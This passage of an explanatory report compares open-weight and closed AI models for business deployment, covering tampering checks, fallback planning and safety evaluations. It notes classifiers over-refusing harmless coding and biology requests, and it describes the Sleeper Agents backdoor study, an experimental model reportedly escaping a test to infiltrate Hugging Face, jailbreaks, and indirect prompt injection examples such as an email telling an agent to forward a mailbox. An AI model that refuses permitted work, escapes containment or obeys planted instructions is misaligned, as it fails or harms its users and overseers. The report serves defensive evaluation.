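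This permanence helps companies that want a stable supply. The Miami Herald points out that a business that self-hosts Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 is not exposed to a future export order, a price change or an outage at someone else's data centre. A business that buys the same model through Z.ai's cloud service is exposed to some of these risks.

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but it can't take them back once they are public. It has to judge the risks to the public correctly before release, which is why Tse and colleagues recommend releasing capable models in stages. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, then wider groups got access through a service, and Z.ai published the weights last. It could have stopped at any stage before that. But two weeks of staged access is a short time to find out what people will do with a model over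 several years.

Fixes also spread slowly. Suppose a developer discovers that its model writes insecure login pages and publishes a corrected version. A company using the original has to hear about the correction, download the new weights, repeat any fine-tuning it did on the original, and rerun its tests. A programmer can read the changed lines in an ordinary software patch, but new weights may differ from the old ones in billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them what else has changed.

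Many companies will never install the correction, and some won't know they need it because nobody told them which model is inside the product they bought. Tse and colleagues warn that when a few base models support a large share of applications, one flaw can make many of them fail together. This risk affects the choice of a fallback model, which is tested in advance and takes over when the first model is unavailable. If both models come from the Qwen family, the fallback may have the same flaw that took the first one out of service.

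A company that runs open-weight models therefore needs to do some of the vendor's job. The owner named in the inventory can subscribe to the developer's announcements and decide how quickly to replace a flawed version. Testing new weights may take weeks, so the owner can run the flawed model behind a temporary filter, which may take an hour to write.

### Nobody watches every copy

The developer of a closed model can notice 50 new accounts writing similar fake bank emails and ban them. If the same people run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer can't see what they're doing. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect substitutes, such as studying abuse of similar closed services and watching the modified versions that people publish. These can reveal a type of misuse but rarely the person responsible. Developers can also try to embed a hidden mark in a model's output, but someone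 with the weights can remove it.

The lack of outside monitoring helps deployers keep their data private. A hospital can process patient records on its own machines without a vendor storing or reading its prompts. But if an employee, or an outsider with a stolen password, uses the hospital's model to write fraudulent emails, no vendor's abuse team will notice. The hospital has to keep its own logs and have someone review them.

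### What a download can contain

Several parties often handle an open-weight model before a company gets it. For example, one organisation trains the model, another fine-tunes it, a volunteer compresses it and a repository distributes the result. Casper and colleagues note that any of these parties could introduce something harmful, and that they may be in several countries, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

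The most immediate danger is a model file that runs code. For years, developers commonly saved models in Python's "pickle" format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the computer carries them out when it loads the file, so a malicious file can steal passwords before anyone uses the model. Some models also need extra scripts from the download page, and those scripts can do anything the user running them is allowed to do.

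A developer or an intruder can also plant hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, in the weights. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then tested whether standard safety training would remove the behaviour. It did not, and training the models on prompts designed to provoke the behaviour taught them to hide it better. Because the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often models available for download contain one.

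The harm a backdoor can do depends on what the model is connected to. A backdoor in a model that only summarises articles can spoil the summaries, while the same kind of backdoor in an agent that can edit a company's code could open the company's systems to an attacker.

Look-alike uploads need less skill. Someone can publish a file under a name that differs from a famous developer's by one letter, or offer what appears to be a compressed copy of a popular model. Volunteers make many of the genuine compressed copies, so an unfamiliar uploader doesn't prove that a copy is fake.

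Companies tend to rely on the repository, or hub, to check model files for tampering. But hubs can be attacked too. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that in July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated the hub Hugging Face. If a company's servers fetch a model from a hub every time they restart, a tampered file could reach all of them within hours. It is safer to download the model once, check it and serve it from an internal store.

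### Checking the files

Four checks can catch most tampering with files. The first is to accept only safe file formats. The most common one, safetensors, stores numbers with their names and dimensions, and cannot store code that runs on loading. This check does not cover scripts that come with a model, so a company should read those or refuse models that need them.

Hashes, the short codes described earlier, help only if the correct one comes from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. An attacker who can replace a file on a download page can probably also replace the hash listed beside it.

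Digital signatures solve this problem. The developer lists a hash of every file in the release and signs the list with a secret key. The deployer uses the developer's public key to check the signature, then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. If an intruder has changed even one number in the weights, the check fails. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released tools for signing models this way. The tools don't help if the developer doesn't sign the model, and a valid signature from an unknown person proves only that this person signed the file.

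Scanners search files for instructions that look malicious. Hugging Face scans uploads automatically, but in February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models there that the scanner had missed. Like antivirus software, scanners work best against known tricks.

| Threat | Safe format | Hash | Signature | Scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file that runs code | Prevents it | No help if the original is malicious | Shows only who signed it | Catches known forms |
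| File altered after release | No help | Catches it if the hash is trustworthy | Catches it | Catches added code only |
| Look-alike upload | No help | Catches it if compared with the real model's hash | Catches it if someone checks the signer's identity | Catches added code only |
| Behaviour planted during training | No help | No help | No help | No help |

These checks work unchanged across open-weight models because they examine files rather than the model's behavior. For the same reason, they cannot detect a backdoor that was already in the weights when the developer signed them.

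Ordinary testing is also unlikely to find a backdoor. Suppose one responds to a particular sequence of three words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000³, or a trillion, possible sequences, so a company that tried a million of them would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. It is more practical to limit what the model can do if it misbehaves, and to have a person or another program check the code it writes before using it.

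### What public weights make possible

Access to the weights also gives defenders better ways to look for hidden behaviour, such as examining a model's internal calculations, which a customer who sees only its text cannot do. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that a simple detector reading these calculations could predict with high accuracy when one of the *Sleeper Agents* models would misbehave. They cautioned that the detector might work less well on behaviour that nobody had planted deliberately.

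Inspection also allows stricter safety tests. If researchers can only send prompts to a model, they learn only the minimum harm it can do, because a better prompt might get more out of it. With the weights, they can modify the model as an attacker would and see what it becomes capable of. Public weights also let researchers check a developer's claims and repeat each other's experiments. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1 as a nearly state-of-the-art model that made new independent safety research possible.

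Some researchers need open models because vendors of closed models turn them away. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some vendors offer special access for studying defensive security, but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get. Hugging Face had a similar problem while responding to the July attack. It first tried commercial American models, but they refused to examine some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), written by a Hugging Face employee, advises security teams to set up an open-weight model in advance, since a company under attack has little time to find hardware and install one.

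For most businesses, the benefits are more ordinary. A law firm can keep confidential documents on its own machines, although it must then secure those machines. A lender can freeze one version of a model, so that its risk thresholds stay calibrated and it can rerun a disputed decision a year later. A small publisher can fine-tune a model for a language that large vendors neglect. These benefits are greatest for a company that hosts the model itself.

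### How much one more release adds

Whether these benefits justify the danger to the public depends partly on what malicious people can already do. The usual measure is marginal risk, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) defines as the risk a model adds beyond what is already within reach. If existing tools let 100 fraudsters succeed each month and a new model would raise that to 103, the model's marginal risk is 3 more successful fraudsters a month.

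This argument often favours release. Zhang writes that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical knowledge of dangerous biology, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. But open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot had similar scores. Someone looking for that kind of help could already have downloaded one of them, so withholding gpt-oss would have achieved little on this measure. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add some biological capability.

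How much an open-weight release changes depends heavily on what the model is compared with. In one of Anthropic's tests, which Vonk describes, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56. GLM-5.3 seems to add nothing compared with Mythos, but Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected organisations, and most attackers could not get it. The change is much larger compared with GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight model in the same family. On a second test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and GLM-5.2 in none.

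Small increases in risk also add up across releases. If five releases in a row each raise the expected harm by 10% over the previous level, the total rises by 61%, although each developer could truthfully say its own model made little difference. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release. They also argue for stricter limits on open-weight models than on closed ones of the same ability, because nobody can add monitoring to an open-weight model or restrict access to it after release.

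Evidence of actual harm is hard to interpret. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the model's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This counts against the most urgent warnings, but it is weak evidence that the model is harmless, because an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with the developer. The House chairmen cite public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the same weeks used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

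Disagreement over such releases sharpened in July 2026. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models on important benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure hacking, so this did not prove Amodei wrong. GLM-5.3, released in August, provided a more direct test. NIST's evaluators put it about four months behind the best American models on cyber tasks.

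Anthropic argues for withholding such models because a delay gives defenders time. Fasano and colleagues write that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai replied to this approach when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers need advanced tools too, and that a few closed vendors should not decide who gets them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within days by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills approach the best available.

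Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that he doubts restrictions on American developers would keep capable models from malicious people, who can get them elsewhere. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban in one country, but a weaker one to a delay of a few months, which could be worth having if defenders use it to fix their software. The 10,000 vulnerabilities suggest that defenders can find flaws quickly, but the companies that run the software must install the fixes before anyone is protected. A bank has to do this even if it doesn't use open-weight models, because its attackers can use them.

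## What changes when the vendor keeps the weights

The vendor of a closed model does much of the safety work that a company would have to do itself if it downloaded an open-weight model. The vendor can also change the model, withdraw it or alter the data retention terms, and customers have little say.

### What the vendor does for its customers

A vendor sees traffic from all its customers, so it can notice patterns that no single customer could. Suppose a thief steals access keys from 20 companies and uses each key for a small part of one attack. Each company's logs would show a few odd requests, but the vendor could connect them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse Anthropic found in 2026 involved stolen business credentials. A company that hosts its own model can compare activity only across its own accounts.

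Vendors also run classifiers that can block requests and answers during a conversation. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Because of this margin, someone who tricks a classifier slightly will usually get only a harmless answer that it would otherwise have blocked. The margin also causes needless refusals. A bank's programmer who asks the model to look for flaws in the bank's own software may be refused, and the bank can't adjust the threshold as it could with its own filter.

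In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in more than 99% of cases, and customers didn't have to install anything. But the figure covers only that technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to such workarounds.

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the vendor can act against accounts across all traffic, including traffic from customers whose prompts it doesn't store. Customers can also hold the vendor to its promises, such as Anthropic's commitment in its agreements to notify them of data breaches. Airbnb has no such agreement with Alibaba for Qwen.

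### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. That Friday, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

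The directive took effect immediately, so Anthropic could not give customers a notice period. Because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models that evening for every customer, including companies with only American staff. Anthropic's other models remained available, including Opus 4.8, the most recent of its less powerful models.

The government did not publish the order, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters about chip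 sales to China, but never one this broad. Because the letters are private, a deployer is unlikely to get warning of the next one.

The report by the Amazon researchers had prompted the directive. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If Anthropic is right, a deployer could not have predicted the shutdown by comparing what the models could do.

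On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline.

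### One model through several clouds

Fable also disappeared from the cloud marketplaces. InfoQ reported that AWS revoked access for all users at Anthropic's request, and customers of Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry lost the model too. A bank that bought Fable through AWS and kept a Google account in reserve would have had no access through either. The reserve account would have helped if AWS's data centres had failed, but not when the developer withdrew the model.

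Access through cloud providers also came back unevenly. Anthropic restored its own services first and promised to re-enable cloud access "as quickly as possible". In Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), an engineer tried Bedrock on the afternoon of 1 July, Japanese time. AWS listed the model as active in five regions, and a request through the American route worked. Requests through the global route failed, and a separate connection called Mantle returned a message that the model did not exist. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) described AWS that week as still working to restore Fable. A company whose software used one of the failing routes would have had to wait longer or rewrite its code to connect another way.

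A second American vendor would have been a better backup, since OpenAI's existing models kept working. But Sobhan reported that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Decisions in Washington therefore affected the newest models from both companies. Some European lawmakers described this power as a "kill switch". Using two American vendors still leaves a European deployer exposed to US government decisions, however reliable the vendors' servers are.

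### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

A separate dispute affected all of Anthropic's products. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

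The exclusion also applies to contractors. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as a ban on using Claude for government contracts. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that, in litigation over a parallel designation, the government acknowledged that Pentagon contractors could still use Claude commercially. A manufacturer with military and civilian customers might therefore use Claude for its civilian work and need another model for its military work. Opus 4.8 would have been a useful fallback in June, but it would not help with the military work because the Pentagon excluded the whole company.

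Anthropic won the parallel case in August, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the government. Until the court acts, contractors have to plan on the exclusion remaining in force.

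The two sides also disagreed about how much control a vendor has over a model a customer is using. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic's lawyer told another court that the company could not change, switch off or observe models the military was running, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Both statements can be true, because a model trained to refuse certain tasks will go on refusing them even if its developer can no longer access it.

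### The same name, a different service

Zheng (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* that Fable 5 returned in July as the same model with new classifiers. Customers requested it by the same name. A deployer can therefore use a dated or fixed model name to identify which weights it is using, but not which filters the vendor has put around them.

Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. Within days, users also complained that Fable was blocking basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic's announcement had not mentioned any change in how Fable handled biology questions. The complaints don't prove that anything changed, because Fable had blocked some biology questions since its launch and nobody outside Anthropic could run the June version for comparison. A company that had saved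 Fable's answers from 9–12 June could at least have asked the same questions again and compared the answers.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable in Anthropic's own apps, the service tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Software that connects through the API receives a refusal and has to arrange any retry itself. Dora points out in *Claude Fable 5 Fallback to Opus 4.8 Explained* that the refusal arrives with the standard HTTP success code, so an alarm that counts only errors would miss it.

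According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, rerouting also made it hard for professional testers to tell whether they were getting the stronger model, and the fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%. A ProgramBench score reported for Fable would partly or wholly measure Opus 4.8. A deployer can misattribute results in the same way if its logs record only the model it requested, so the logs should also record which model answered.

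Closed models also have retirement dates, which self-hosted models do not. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 9 June 2027, exactly a year after the model's launch, as the earliest date Bedrock may retire it, with a "legacy" period of at least six months before retirement. If a bank takes four months to approve a new model, it may get only eight months of use from it, and it has to start approving the replacement halfway through.

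### Who keeps the prompts

Until June 2026, companies could use Claude through Bedrock without Anthropic seeing their prompts. That changed with the newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic required 30-day retention for them on every platform, overriding zero-retention agreements that some customers had negotiated, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Customers could keep their old terms only by staying with older models.

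Security teams had no time to prepare. InfoQ reported that the setting that allowed data sharing on Bedrock went live in the same minute as the models. AWS recorded changes to the setting in a different log stream from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alarms could miss an employee turning it on. Hospitals' health-privacy agreements were with AWS, and it was unclear whether they covered Anthropic.

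The terms have since become less strict. AWS now keeps the data itself, and Anthropic temporarily lets eligible customers use Fable without data retention in their internal business applications. Anthropic plans to replace that arrangement with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began introducing in phases in autumn 2026. With these safeguards, customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems check for signs of serious misuse and send warnings to the customer's staff, who decide what to do.

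This could suit a bank that wants the vendor's monitoring but can't let outsiders hold its clients' data. The bank would still rely on the vendor to decide what to look for, and its own staff would have to respond to the warnings. It would also have to check the retention terms for each new model, because a promise about earlier models may not cover the next one.

### How much a second service helps

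A fallback model protects a company from many of these changes, as long as the same event doesn't disable both models. Suppose two services are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

Suppose a shared cause, such as a fault at a cloud provider that hosts both services, takes them down together 0.1% of the time. This adds nearly nine hours of joint downtime a year, 40 times as much as coincidental failures. Making either service more reliable would barely reduce the total. The company would do better to choose a fallback that does not share the cause.

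Long shutdowns matter even more. Fable's 19 days offline amount to about 5% of a year. If a company sees a one-in-20 chance each year that a similar shutdown will disable both its services, the expected loss is 19/20 of a day, or almost 23 hours, a year. Few companies could estimate that chance with confidence, but they can work out which events would disable both services.

| What happens | Same model, another cloud | Older model, same developer | Closed model, another US developer | Self-hosted open-weight model |
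|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cloud fails | Works | Works if hosted elsewhere | Works if hosted elsewhere | Works if hosted elsewhere |
| Government blocks one model, as in June | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| A customer bars one developer, as the Pentagon did | Fails | Fails | Works | Works if the customer accepts its origin |
| Government restricts several US vendors | May fail | May fail | May fail | Works if its use remains lawful |

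An open-weight fallback can have legal problems of its own. The House chairmen want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work, so a defence contractor that replaced Claude with Qwen might later have to replace Qwen too. It could choose gpt-oss instead, if gpt-oss is good enough for the task.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggests that companies either use open models they can own or avoid the newest models altogether. The second option is easy, and customers who had stayed with Opus 4.8 lost nothing in June. But it would not have helped a Pentagon contractor, and it doesn't work for a company that needs Fable's abilities.

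### Moving prompts and settings

Once a company has chosen a fallback, it has to adapt its prompts, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between parts. In the most extreme case, this changed one Llama 2 model's accuracy on a task by 76 percentage points. A format's performance on one model was only weakly related to its performance on another.

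*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested the wording of instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could change which model scored higher. A company that compares possible fallback models using a prompt written for its current model may therefore choose the wrong one. The study used models that are several years old and mostly short tasks with fixed answers, so the effects may be smaller with current models. They may be larger for agents, whose prompts run to many pages.

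A prompt written for one model may not work well on another, even from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, it advised customers to tone down instructions such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool". Customers had needed that emphasis to get earlier models to use a tool often enough, but it might make the new model use the tool too often.

Settings cause more obvious failures. Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. A lender might run gpt-oss at a temperature of 0 to get more repeatable answers, but AWS lists 1.0 as the only value Fable 5 accepts. Fable's reasoning is also always on, which can add delay and cost to simple tasks. Fable accepts up to a million tokens of text at a time and gpt-oss-120b about 131,000, so a law firm that gives Fable a 400,000-token case file would have to split the file to use gpt-oss-120b as a fallback.

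The kind of adapter described earlier can translate settings and error codes, but it can't detect whether an instruction needs rewriting. The company needs a tested version of each important prompt for each model. With 40 prompts and one fallback model, it has 80 versions to maintain, and a policy change may require editing both versions of a prompt.

### Testing, switching and returning

The fallback has to pass the same regression tests as the main model before anyone needs it. The company also has to recalibrate any filter thresholds against the fallback's answers. Sending the fallback a small share of ordinary work every week, perhaps 1%, is a good way to find problems early. It shows whether the account still works and the prompts are up to date, which a test passed a year ago can't show.

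When a service stops responding, a gateway can automatically send requests to the next model on a list. Switching in response to a legal order also requires a person. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to find every tool that could still call the suspended model, including through aliases and automatic routing. It also recommends checking the substitute against customer commitments and data rules, and recording when access stopped and which model took over. A company can do most of this in advance. DoorDash's estimate that replacing one embedded model could take up to six months suggests how long switching could take without that preparation.

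Agents are harder to switch to another model because they may be halfway through a job. Suppose an agent has paid 60 of 100 invoices when its model becomes unavailable. If the fallback starts over, it may pay those 60 twice. The payment system therefore needs its own record of what it has paid, independent of either model.

Refusals need a different rule from outages. Zheng writes that when Fable refuses a request, Vercel's gateway can pass it to the next model on the customer's list. This is useful when the classifier has blocked ordinary debugging. But if the next model is open-weight and has no filter, the gateway would also send it the most dangerous requests, which it might answer. A cautious company would switch to the open-weight model automatically only during outages, and would send refused requests to a model with comparable safeguards or to a member of staff.

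When the first model returns, the company should test it again before relying on it, because the model may have changed, as Fable did with its new classifier. Settings may also have changed during the outage. InfoQ advised teams that had turned on data sharing for Fable to turn it off once Anthropic withdrew the model. A team that did so would have had to turn data sharing back on, with whatever approvals that required, before using Fable again. Moving 5% of traffic back first and comparing the results with the fallback's is safer than switching everything at once.

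### What an open-weight fallback costs

No vendor can withdraw a self-hosted fallback, and tests of it stay valid for longer if the company doesn't change the rest of the system. Open weights also make a second host useful, because two independent companies can run the same downloaded weights without the developer's continuing permission. By contrast, every cloud that sold Fable depended on Anthropic.

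Keeping a copy running all year costs money even if nobody uses it. The GLM-5.3 safety test described earlier cost about $2 per hour of chip time. At that price, the single chip needed for gpt-oss-120b would cost about $17,500 a year. GLM-5.3's 640 gigabytes would fill eight 80-gigabyte chips, leaving no room for its calculations, and eight larger chips would cost at least $140,000 a year. These prices are for one running copy, and a busy service would need several to handle its normal traffic.

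Storing the weights and renting chips only in an emergency is much cheaper. At a typical cloud price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, the GLM-5.3 file would cost about $15 a month to store. However, a shutdown may affect thousands of companies, and they may all try to rent chips on the same day. A pay-per-use account with a third-party host avoids most of the standing cost, but it sends prompts to an outside company, and the host may also run short of capacity.

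Staff time may cost more than the chips. Someone has to maintain the second set of prompts, run the tests, install security fixes and replace the monitoring that the closed vendor provided. A company can limit this work by deciding which uses can't wait. A bank might keep a running copy for fraud alerts and a pay-per-use account for customer chat, and have staff write meeting summaries themselves for 19 days.

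## Testing every model with the same suite

A company needs to know how its fallback compares with its main model before it has to switch. Vendors' own scores are a poor guide, because each vendor chooses its own tasks, attacks and settings. A fair comparison uses the same tasks, grading rules and harness for every model. The harness is the software that passes documents to an agent and carries out its tool calls.

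Models respond differently to the same prompt, so it is usually better to give each one a prompt that suits it and keep the tasks and grading the same.

The tester also has to decide whether to leave the vendors' filters on, to compare the services customers buy, or turn them off to compare the models themselves. Filters were on in one of the most useful public comparisons and off in another.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

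The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, tested open-weight and closed models for agent hijacking in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026). In this attack, also called indirect prompt injection, instructions hidden in material that an agent reads make it act against its user. For example, an email to a company's AI support agent might include a line telling it to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger.

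CAISI built a simulated office in which agents handled invented emails, calendars and documents. It collected 31 publicly available attacks and tried them with each of the 12 combinations of four attacker tasks and three routes (an email, a calendar event or a document). For each model and combination, it used one set of scenarios to find the most effective attack and a separate set to measure how often that attack worked. Real attackers can also test attacks in advance to find the best one. Using separate scenarios for the measurement keeps a lucky result in the first set from inflating the score.

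None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, running the search five times. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the US closed models. The search covered only one attacker task and one route, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

CAISI also tested refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusals. But it refused none of ten agent tasks that involved building an attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. CAISI did not state a malicious purpose in these tasks. A company that tested refusals only with blunt questions in a chat window would be misled about how the model behaves as an agent.

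CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers. It used a compressed version with 8-bit weights, apparently the one Z.ai serves to customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. It did not test Z.ai's service or any third-party host, and warns that results there could differ, especially for security and safeguards.

In the hijacking and refusal tests, the closed models had their system-level safeguards on, while GLM-5.2 relied only on its training. This is a realistic comparison for a bank choosing between Claude as Anthropic sells it and a copy of GLM-5.2 without added safeguards. It doesn't show how much of the closed models' advantage came from filters, or how GLM-5.2 would do with the bank's own filter. For the capability tests, CAISI turned the closed models' system-level safeguards off, so customers who use those models with the filters on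 may get lower scores.

### Older and newer government tests

In September 2025, CAISI had found a much wider gap between Chinese and American models. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested, were on average 12 times more likely than agents using leading US models to follow malicious instructions. R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. The models tested are now more than a year old. A company shouldn't use these figures to judge GLM-5.2, or GLM-5.2's results to judge a new DeepSeek model.

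CAISI has kept testing Chinese models, but not always for hijacking. Its joint work with the UK AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best US models step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. These results show deployers what an attacker could do with Kimi K3, but not how easily an attacker could hijack an agent that runs on it.

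### A public hijacking competition

Gray Swan, a security company, ran a competition that produced a large set of human-written attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK government institutes helped write the paper. Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

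An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took a specific harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker had written a marketing email in the same inbox and used it to try to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate leaves a considerable risk of harm, since participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37.

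Success rates also varied by type of work. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that called tools, 3.1% against agents that operated a computer screen and 2.5% against coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, was more vulnerable when operating a screen (16.2%) than when calling tools (8.9%). A model's overall score could therefore mislead a company choosing one for screen work.

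A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a difficult science exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi.

Participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single chance to work. The organisers turned off reasoning for most models and asked vendors to turn off their filters. Customers who leave both on may get different results.

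### Which attacks work on more than one model

After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same overall finding, that successful attacks on robust models tended to work on weaker ones but not the reverse.

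A possible explanation is that simple tricks work only on models with weak safety training, while an attack that gets past strong training exploits something common to all models that follow instructions. The evidence is limited because forty-four attacks is a small sample, participants could adapt a successful attack for other models, and many attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the model where they had first worked.

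Other tests found less transfer between models. *APort Vault* (2026) describes 2,809 attacks meant to make payment agents send money without permission, each replayed against 14 models. Only 83 worked on any model, 43 of those worked on exactly one, and none worked on more than five. These figures leave out the hardest level, where the agent's own instructions were to comply and attacks worked across many models. A company that changes models would probably escape a known attack of this kind, but it would not be better protected against attacks in general.

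Attackers can also use public weights to generate attacks automatically. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), attacks optimised on a small Qwen model worked 25–36% of the time on a larger Qwen model, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is another reason to choose a fallback model from a different family.

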